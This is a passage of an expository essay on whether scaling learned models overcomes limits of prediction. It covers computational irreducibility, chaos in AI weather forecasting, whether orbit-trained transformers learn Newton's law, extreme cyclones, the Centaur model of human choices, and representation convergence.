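Guerzhoy objects that the argument needs a method that works for *every* D, while the claim is about one D, the distribution of human behaviour. The proof doesn't use the fact that the behaviour is human. The same proof would therefore "prove" that it is intractable to learn the labels of ImageNet photographs, which networks do learn, or whether an image is brighter than a certain value, which is trivial.

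He draws a comparison with an NP-hard problem in which someone has to choose true or false for each of many variables so as to satisfy a list of conditions. The problem is hard in general, but it becomes easy if each condition mentions only two variables. Showing that some lists are hard therefore doesn't show that a particular list is hard.

One defence is that D isn't completely arbitrary, because the proof covers only distributions that a computer can sample quickly. Guerzhoy answers that these distributions still include much that people never do, such as producing strings that break every rule of grammar. Another defence is that people can carry out almost any algorithm, so human behaviour must contain hard cases. But people usually need pen and paper for a long algorithm, and data that include the written steps are much easier to learn from. If the data leave out something essential,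 such as the secret key to a code, learning fails for a reason that has little to do with human intelligence.

Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that the real task must be at least as hard as Dr. Ingenia's, since she has perfect data. That would follow if every change they made had simplified the task, but they also required success on every D, which makes it harder. Guerzhoy's objection therefore seems decisive against the proof, though he doesn't claim to show that human behaviour is learnable.

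Language models already predict human text far better than chance, which suggests that human text is unlike the distributions that make the problem hard. This performance doesn't contradict a theorem about how the required computation grows with n, and van Rooij and colleagues deny that it is human-level or can scale up.

The no-free-lunch theorems depend on functions with no pattern, but this theorem covers data produced by a short, fast rule that a learner can't feasibly find. Each fast learner fails on some distribution of this kind, so this is a per-model limit. A good cipher probably comes closer to a common limit. Testing every 128-bit key would take the machine in the table about ten trillion years, and nobody knows a much quicker way to break the best ciphers. Anyone who has the key can decode the messages immediately, so for a particular key this is a set-up limit too.

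### Processes without a shortcut

The simple equation for population growth lets us calculate a population's size after a thousand time units without calculating the steps in between. Other processes may have no such shortcut. In *A New Kind of Science*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls these processes computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn their outcome is to do about as much computation as the process itself does.

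His standard example, Rule 30, works on a row of 0s and 1s. Each cell in the next row depends on the cell above it and that cell's two neighbours. If the left neighbour is 0, the new cell is 1 when either of the other two is 1. If the left neighbour is 1, the new cell is 1 only when both of the others are 0. From a single 1 surrounded by 0s, the rule produces 111, then 11001, 1101111 and 110010001. The middle column starts 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continues with no obvious pattern. The obvious way to find its millionth entry is to compute a million rows.

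Parts of Rule 30 do have shortcuts. From the third row on, every row begins 1, 1, 0, and the fourth cell alternates between 0 and 1, so the millionth row begins 1, 1, 0, 1. Wolfram thinks every irreducible system has infinitely many such "pockets" of reducibility and that scientists mostly study these, according to a passage quoted in *Computational irreducibility and the limits to AI* (2024).

Wolfram's essay *Can AI Solve Science?* treats computational irreducibility as a hard limit on what AI can do in scientific research. He argues that an AI system may find pockets of reducibility that people have missed, but it can't create a shortcut where none exists. He concludes, in a passage Sagittarius A-Star quotes in the forum thread *Stephen Wolfram*, that AI gives science a new and "rather human-like" way to use reducibility.

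It is hard to prove that a particular process is irreducible, because the proof has to exclude every possible shortcut. However, the time hierarchy theorem shows, by a diagonal argument, that some problems need about as much time as their known solutions take. If a process has no shortcut, every predictor faces the same limit, including people and hand-written programs. A network that answers in one pass is especially restricted, because it does the same amount of work for row ten as for row one million. If it can run code, it can compute the rows like any other computer. A thousand times more computation then lets it compute a thousand times more steps, but doesn't let it skip any.

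### How errors grow in a weather forecast

Rule 30 starts from a row that is known exactly, whereas a weather forecast starts from measurements, which contain small errors. In a chaotic system, those errors grow until they ruin the forecast. Wolfram, in *Intrinsic limits in science*, suspects that chaos seems to limit prediction only because people haven't analysed every part of the system, but most research on weather treats the limit as real.

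Suppose a wind forecast starts with an error of 0.1 metres per second, the error doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 10 metres per second. The error has to grow a hundredfold, which takes 6.6 doublings, so the forecast lasts 6.6 days. Making the initial measurements ten times more precise adds 3.3 days, and making them a thousand times more precise adds 10. Each extra day requires doubling the precision, but there is no final limit, because more precise measurements always extend the forecast.

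In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is even harder to predict than this. Using a simplified model of turbulence, he found that errors in small movements of air grow much faster than errors in large ones, then spread to the large ones. If removing the errors at one scale extended the forecast by four days, and each smaller scale added half as much as the one before, all the improvements together could never add more than eight days. Researchers now often use the name "butterfly effect" only for this finite limit.

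In Lorenz's model, even the largest weather patterns became unpredictable after about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week figure to a slightly older source, a 1966 report of errors that doubled every five days. At that rate, errors would be only seven times larger after two weeks. Estimates of the limit from later models range from 15 to a little over 20 days, depending on the region and the method.

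### Learned weather models and the butterfly effect

In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) compared Pangu-Weather, a network trained on 39 years of weather records, with ICON, a conventional model that solves the equations of physics. Both models made groups of forecasts from nearly identical starting states on 26 June 2021, and Selz and Craig measured how far the winds within each group drifted apart.

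ICON and Pangu-Weather behaved much alike when the starting differences were as large as the errors in current measurements. Differences a thousand times smaller grew extremely fast at first in ICON, as Lorenz's theory predicts. In Pangu-Weather, their energy only tripled in three days and ended about 100,000 times lower than in ICON. A meteorologist who had only Pangu-Weather would conclude that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely.

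Selz and Craig's larger study, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), tested six learned models on the same date. They checked for six signs of the effect, such as the differences growing first where it rains, and no learned model showed all six. They also ran 45-day forecasts with starting differences of ten sizes to find where each model's predictability levelled off.

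| Model | Fast growth of tiny differences | Limit on forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| ICON | Yes | 12 to 13 days |
| Pangu-Weather and Aurora | No | None |
| NeuralGCM on an ordinary processor | No | None |
| NeuralGCM on a graphics chip | Yes, from rounding noise | About 17 days |
| GraphCast on a graphics chip | Yes, from rounding noise | About 15 days |

The limits in the last two rows are artifacts of the hardware. Graphics chips round numbers more coarsely, and the rounding errors were larger than the differences the researchers had introduced. All these results come from one starting date. They were compared with another model because nobody can rerun the real atmosphere.

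Selz and Craig attribute the missing butterfly effect to the training data. The records of past weather contain errors about a thousand times larger than the differences in the test, so a network can't learn the effects of such small differences from them. On this explanation, the missing butterfly effect is a set-up limit, which fits the finding that the models' size and design mattered little.

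In a newer study, *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) also attribute the missing butterfly effect to the training data, but to a different property of the data. They trained networks with the same design and training objective on a simple artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks that received only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. Those that received the full data reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

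Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps, showed a similar pattern. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The one-hour version showed something like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is harder to interpret, because the one-hour version has to run 24 times as often and so has more chances to add errors.

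If Hassanzadeh and colleagues are right, abstraction improves these forecasts, because a network that never receives the small, fast movements can still learn their average effect on the large ones without being affected by errors in the small ones. Losing the small-scale detail does matter for other purposes, such as finding out how predictable the atmosphere is.

Learned forecasting also needs far less data than an earlier calculation suggested. That calculation put the requirement at 10^30 years of records, assuming that a forecaster would look for a past day that closely matched the present one and copy what happened next. Networks have learned to forecast from about 40 years of records, partly because they can apply what happened in one region to similar weather in another. As with Dr. Ingenia's problem, a task that is impractical for one method or in the worst case may still be practical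 for a learner whose biases suit the data.

### Forecasts from an adjusted starting state

Vonich and Hakim asked how far ahead a learned model could forecast from the best possible starting state. They used a small version of GraphCast and 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. For each starting time, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and used calculus to find which changes to the starting state would have reduced the error. They adjusted the starting state this way many times, much as training adjusts a model's parameters.

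After ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error on average than the originals, and 77% less in the worst case. For 61 of the starting times, the researchers adjusted the state to fit 32 days of weather. These forecasts stayed above the usual threshold for usefulness for 27.5 days, and some skill remained detectable until day 33.

Nobody can forecast with this method, because it requires the later weather as an input. Vonich and Hakim offer it as proof that such starting states exist. They suggest that small errors may affect large weather patterns less than Lorenz thought. If so, the missing butterfly effect might not be a fault in learned models.

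But a starting state that leads to the right weather in GraphCast need not be closer to the true state of the atmosphere. GraphCast is chaotic too, and its errors double about once a day, so a change of one part in a billion can grow to full size in about 30 days. Someone who knows the outcome could choose such changes to cancel the model's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim started Pangu-Weather from GraphCast's adjusted states, its average reduction in error peaked at 21% on day four, when GraphCast's was 62%. They accept that the adjustments correct a mixture of measurement errors and GraphCast's faults.

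They also have evidence that steering isn't the whole explanation. The average adjustment strengthened a large tropical circulation that, according to other studies, the weather records underestimate, and the method worked equally well with a second set of records. Pangu-Weather also couldn't use all the adjusted information, since it takes in fewer variables. The experiment is a good reason to doubt that two weeks is an exact limit, but it doesn't show that a real forecast could reach 30 days. Selz and Craig consider conventional models more reliable on this question.

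The limit on real forecasts, whatever its exact length, is a set-up limit as long as better instruments extend it. If Lorenz was right, there is also a common limit that no realistic improvement in instruments would extend, and it applies to conventional models and human forecasters too.

### Exact paths and long-run statistics

Chaos limits predictions of a system's exact path much more than predictions of its statistics. One example is a rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Sequences that start at 0.3 and 0.300001 look unrelated after about twenty steps, because the difference between them doubles at each step on average. Yet a typical sequence spends half its time above 0.5, so someone who can't predict the hundredth number can still give the right odds that it will be above 0.5.

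Climate is the statistics of weather. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Hamburg on a given day ten years from now, but records give a good estimate of how often it rains there in that month. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that models trained on simplified output from detailed climate simulations can closely reproduce the main statistics of those simulations. They also warn that in simple test systems, learned models with missing variables gave the wrong response to outside influences. Statistics that match the past may therefore be wrong for a warmer climate or an unprecedented storm.

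## Whether learned models find rules that hold beyond their data

A network can forecast ordinary weather well without learning rules that would also hold for an unprecedented storm. Very different rules can give almost the same predictions on familiar cases, so researchers train a model on one kind of case and test it on another. Planetary orbits are a convenient subject because physicists already know the rule a model should find.

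### Planetary orbits and Newton's law

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. His rules predicted the planets' positions very accurately but applied only to orbits. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that acts between any two bodies and is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

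Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits, as Kepler's laws do, also learns the Newtonian mechanics that explains them. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded every position at regular intervals. They divided each axis into 7,000 bins, gave each bin its own token, and trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. For predictions a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that nothing had moved.

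Next, they fine-tuned the network, which means they trained it further on a small new dataset, to predict the force on each planet of our own solar system. The network received 1% of the true forces as examples. A short formula gives the force from the masses and positions, so a network that already used Newtonian mechanics should have needed few examples, but its predictions were poor.

In a larger version with 10,000 simulated systems, Vafa and colleagues looked for the law implied by the network's predictions using symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass and didn't depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time, so the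 task was feasible. Training the network on simpler data, with only two bodies of similar mass in each system, didn't help.

Such networks may instead learn only what they need to predict the next move, as an experiment with the board game Othello suggests. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves until the move each network rated most likely to come next was almost always legal. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right one. A network that only has to predict moves can treat two boards as the same if they allow the same moves. This abstraction works better for predicting moves than for answering other questions about the game.

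Even so, some of what the networks learned transferred to a new task. In predicting which player had more pieces, a transformer first trained on moves reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random parameters. Vafa and colleagues therefore give stronger evidence that the networks lack a complete model of the board than that they learned nothing useful about it.

### Whether the test erased the physics

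Fine-tuning changes the network being tested. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment with a frozen transformer of the same size. They fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal values, to predict the force. On 50 sets of orbits outside the training range, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning in the style of Vafa and colleagues, the correlation was 0.05. A linear probe on the raw inputs reached only 0.45, so much of the first probe's accuracy came from using the frozen network's internal values.

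Internò and colleagues attribute the damage to narrow fine-tuning data. Every star in that data had the same mass, so the network could reduce its error there without keeping all it had learned about other systems. The network's internal signals for a planet's speed and distance weakened, while the signal for mass remained.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars, the original networks predicted badly, and a frozen probe had an average error of about 140%. Fine-tuning cut the error to 18% because the networks learned the answer from the new examples.

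But a probe shows only that a quantity can be read from the network, and the network may not use it. Vafa and colleagues had already raised this objection to probes. Several descriptions of the same situation may be readable, and a probe can't show which one produces the predictions. Symbolic regression on the probe's output found the correct inverse-square term, but also a leftover term that depended on distance and mass. The two experiments are compatible if the network held much of the information about force in a form that fine-tuning on a few examples damaged. In that case, it would be wrong to say that the network contains no physics, but the failure would still affect anyone who adapts a network in the usual way.

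### From ellipses to forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in the network's inductive biases. They first replaced the bins with ordinary coordinates. Neighbouring bins begin as unrelated tokens, so the original transformer had to learn from data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, and it learned this only roughly. But with coordinates, small errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training largely fixed this.

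The network then predicted well but still represented ellipses better than forces. What changed this was the number of past positions it received. For a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives approximately

$$\vec r(t+\Delta t)\approx 2\,\vec r(t)-\vec r(t-\Delta t)-\Delta t^2\,\frac{GM}{|\vec r(t)|^3}\,\vec r(t)$$

where r is the planet's position relative to the sun, M is the sun's mass and G is the gravitational constant. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the sun's pull. Liu and colleagues set GM to 1 and Δt to 0.2, so for a planet at distance 1 the straight line misses by about 0.04. A network that receives only two positions has to work out the pull to correct the miss. One that receives a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

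Linear probes supported this explanation. The scores in the table are R², the share of the variation in a quantity that a probe recovers.

| Past positions received | Force | Shape of the ellipse | Error of long forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | Lower |

The last column matters most for the argument about scaling because it shows that better prediction does not always lead to deeper laws. The network with the better representation of force made the worse forecasts, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less affected by noise than a calculation from two points.

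Liu and colleagues chose the restriction because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two positions, though the restriction is a much weaker hint than the law itself. All their planets orbited a sun of the same mass, and they only speculate that the network with forces would work better in unfamiliar situations.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, did test changed orbits. They kept the tokens and the next-position prediction but added other training objectives. One was to output the planet's angular momentum, which combines mass, distance and sideways speed and stays constant along an orbit. With this objective, the typical forecast error over five training runs fell from about 0.93 to 0.37 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun), and every run improved. The network didn't use the angular momentum output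 when forecasting, so the extra objective must have changed the predictor itself. But when the versions with and without the objective also received velocities and masses, the objective helped in only three of five runs.

They then fine-tuned several networks on 25 forces per orbit and tested them on changed orbits without further training. They scored predictions by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions match and averages 0 for random directions. The plain network scored 0.34 on the original orbits and 0.27 when the star's mass doubled. A network with positions measured from the star, and with an added objective about how its internal state changes over time, scored 0.54 and 0.41. Part of the gain carried over to the changed orbits, but these scores come from a single training run and are far below the 1 that Newton's law would give.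 At a given position, doubling the star's mass changes only the force's strength, which the cosine ignores, so the test doesn't show whether the networks got the strength right.

Here too, networks that forecast more accurately didn't always follow physical laws more closely. The most accurate of the main forecasting networks let angular momentum drift more than a less accurate one did.

Some failures on changed systems come from missing information rather than a wrong rule. Christou and colleagues also trained a network to forecast a pendulum's motion from two images, using learned equations of motion. Its error in acceleration rose from 0.41 to 1.65 when they doubled the pendulum's mass without giving the network the new value. The mass may not be apparent from two images, so even a physicist with the right equations might have done badly.

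### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather is a harder test because nobody can write its rule in one line. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), by Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues, examines gray swans, events that are physically possible but too rare to appear in the record. The researchers removed the strongest storms from the training data, trained several versions of FourCastNet, a weather network, and tested them on Category 5 cyclones, the strongest class.

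| Cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 in training | Everyday weather | Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|---|
| All included | Good | Benchmark for the other versions |
| None, anywhere | About as good | Failed to forecast their strength |
| None in one ocean basin | About as good | Some skill in that basin |

The network could apply what it had learned about strong storms in one ocean to another, even though its inputs implicitly reveal the location. But it couldn't extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones, and this failure didn't show up in its accuracy on everyday weather. In a later study of Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024, Sun and colleagues called transfer between regions "translocation."

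The training objective may partly explain such failures. A network trained to minimize squared error with a single number forecasts an average of the possible outcomes, so it will seem to miss an unlikely record even if it has learned the correct probabilities. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) argues that the tendency to underestimate extremes depends on the loss and the training data but not on the architecture, provided the network has enough capacity.

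Probabilistic networks, which forecast a range of outcomes and the odds of each, avoid this averaging. *Beyond the record* (2026) notes that earlier tests on record-breaking weather used networks that gave only a single forecast, and its own results are evidence against the claim that AI forecasts generally fail beyond historical extremes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports an advantage for probabilistic networks on record-breaking heat. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three probabilistic networks on 178 cyclones. The two in operational use improved on a leading conventional system by a larger percentage near cyclones than globally.

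These results don't answer Sun and colleagues' question, because the networks could learn from other severe weather. A temperature that breaks the record in one city may be ordinary in another, so a network could forecast it well through translocation, by applying what it learned from other places. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) still calls poor performance on unprecedented extremes a fundamental limitation, and compares it with the problem of projecting a climate that nobody has observed.

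*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a closer counterpart to the cyclone experiment. Its model, StormGen, was trained without 96 of the most extreme rainstorms in the data, including Hurricane Harvey. Given the opening rainfall of each excluded storm and a setting for an extreme storm, it generated 32 possible continuations. Many exceeded the maximum duration and intensity in the training data. This shows that a learned model can produce events beyond its record. But the setting specified in advance that each storm would be extreme, which a forecaster would have to predict.

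### A general model of human choices

Centaur is an attempt to find rules that hold across psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) built it by fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on written records of 160 experiments. The records contain more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from the experiment's instructions and the participant's earlier choices.

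Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on three kinds of change. One experiment kept a decision problem from the fine-tuning data but replaced its story about spaceships with one about magic carpets. Another offered three options where the fine-tuning data had only two. The third tested logical reasoning, which the fine-tuning data didn't cover. Centaur predicted people's choices better than the original Llama in all three. However, the experiments were new only relative to the fine-tuning data. Llama had already been trained on an enormous amount of text that may well have included psychology and logic puzzles.

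Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, who are critics of Centaur, tested whether it also behaves like a person. In a memory task where people usually recall about seven digits, it recalled as many as 256. In a reaction-time test, it produced responses as fast as one millisecond. Human limits on memory and speed apply in every experiment, so a general model of human thinking should include them.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova and colleagues, 2025) found that Centaur predicts well when it sees a participant's real choices at each step, but that its behaviour differs systematically from people's when it has to generate a whole series of choices on its own. Predicting one step at a time is easier because the real choices keep the model's errors from building up. A participant who has pressed the left button ten times, for example, will probably press it again, and a model can predict this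 without capturing the reason for the choice.

When Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition, they infer that a model that matches people's behaviour also shares their mechanisms. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions this inference. The orbit experiments support the doubt, because they show that a network can predict a planet's path from an ellipse without using the force that causes the orbit. Centaur's success on changed tasks is good evidence that it has learned patterns broader than any one experiment, but the memory test suggests that it still lacks some of the simplest facts about people.

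### What success at many goals implies

The experiments so far looked for a rule inside trained networks. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues (2025) instead ask what an agent must have learned if it succeeds at many goals. They prove that one can extract an accurate predictive model of the agent's environment from its behaviour.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) lists the assumptions. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can observe the state fully, and every state can be reached from every other. The next state depends only on the present state and the action, with fixed probabilities. The agent is given a goal and always acts the same way in the same circumstances. It must do nearly as well as the best possible agent on a wide range of goals, including ones with many steps.

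An ideal agent's choices can reveal the probabilities behind them. Suppose that pressing a button turns on a green light 30% of the time, and that the agent may choose one of two goals for its next 100 presses: "at most k green lights" or "more than k". When k is 29, the agent chooses "more than k", which has a 54% chance of success. When k is 30, it chooses "at most k", which has a 55% chance. Anyone who sees the choice change at 30 can estimate the probability of green as 30%, even if the agent never states it. The theorem needs long goals because a choice about a single press would show only that green is less likely than not.

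The agent can be imperfect. If it may choose the worse goal whenever that goal is at least 80% as likely to succeed as the better one, it can choose wrongly in this example only when k is 29 or 30. The later paper extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe, though randomness in the agent's behaviour makes the extracted model less accurate. The paper also shows that even less general agents contain enough information for a model.

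The theorem shows only that an agent with broad competence has a predictive model. It leaves open whether training will produce such an agent, so it doesn't imply that scaling must produce an understanding of the world. This model is also only a set of probabilities for what happens next. An agent could have such a model of the planets by continuing their ellipses, with no idea of force, as long as its predictions covered every situation in which its goals arose. So the theorem doesn't conflict with Vafa and colleagues' results, and their network had no goals in any case.

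Even the predictive model may be accurate about only some events. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that an agent may need high accuracy only for the events that determine whether it succeeds. A delivery robot, for example, needs to predict which doors will be locked but not how the curtains will move, so its success at deliveries doesn't guarantee that its predictions about curtains will be accurate.

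### Whether different models converge

If large models are all discovering the same rules, their internal descriptions should grow more alike. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that this is happening. As image models and language models get larger, they measure the distance between items more similarly, despite being trained on different kinds of data. Huh and colleagues suggest that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms.

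Similarity scores can rise with network size even when real similarity does not. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 pairs, but two 48-layer networks give 2,304, so larger networks are more likely to get a high score by luck. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for this by measuring how much similarity remained after they shuffled the items, which destroys any real match. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), most of the growth in overall similarity disappeared after the correction. Agreement about which items are nearest neighbours still grew with network size.

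Two models can give items the same nearest neighbours but place them at different relative distances. Suppose one model places "cat", "dog", "car" and "truck" at 0, 1, 3 and 4 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1, 50 and 52. In both, cat and dog are nearest neighbours, and so are car and truck. But the gap between dog and car is twice the gap between cat and dog in the first model and 49 times in the second.

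The correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that applying it to the best match over many layers can remove the growth in overall similarity, so they consider it an open question whether models converge in that stronger sense.

Models can also converge for reasons other than learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Untrained networks with random parameters had a similarity score of 0.864, against 0.612 for trained ones, so much of the similarity came from their common design. The trained models were similar mostly in how they processed their input, and were most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that some of the apparent agreement between models may reflect shared accidental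 correlations.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence that models converge as overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what they converge to. What they converge to matters more for generality than whether they converge. Two networks that each receive a hundred past positions of a planet might agree almost perfectly because both represent ellipses. As with Levins's biological models, agreement between the networks can't reveal an error they share.

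### Which failures scale can fix

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of scale directly for one failure, the poor map that a network forms when positions are split into bins. They used a simple wave in place of an orbit and found that the map's error followed

$$1-R^2\approx 0.52\,\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}}$$

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. More data therefore improves the map, but bins that are ten times finer need about fourteen times as much data. In larger runs with 7,000 bins, the improvement slowed, and making each token's internal description bigger hardly helped. Reducing the number of bins to 128 helped dramatically.

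No comparable measurement exists for forces. Vafa and colleagues used 20 billion tokens and one size of transformer, and nobody in this debate has reported the same test with a network a thousand times larger. They also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of those times, without saying that the numbers were forces. The models mostly predicted the missing values poorly. Newton's law surely appeared many times in the training data of all three, so they failed to recognise where it applied. Newer models might do much better, especially if they can run code to test formulas.

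| Failure | What has helped | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Poor map of positions | More data, up to a point; fewer bins or ordinary coordinates | Little, for this simple case |
| Ellipses represented better than forces | Receiving only two past positions | Whether a much larger network would find forces without this restriction |
| Poor force predictions after fine-tuning | A frozen network with a linear probe; added training objectives, partly | Whether the gains hold for the strength of the force |
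| Category 5 cyclones without strong examples | Strong examples from another ocean | The same test with much larger or probabilistic networks |
| Centaur's superhuman memory | No remedy reported in the tests described here | Training on tasks that reveal human limits |

Scale alone seems least likely to fix the last of these, since a larger language model would probably remember even more digits. The cyclone failure is harder to classify. The data lacked examples of strong storms, which suggests a set-up limit, but weak and strong storms obey the same physics, and a conventional weather model can simulate a Category 5 cyclone without an example of one. The missing examples would therefore matter less to a learner whose inductive bias led it from weak storms to the underlying physics. No experiment has shown whether a larger network of the same kind would acquire that bias.
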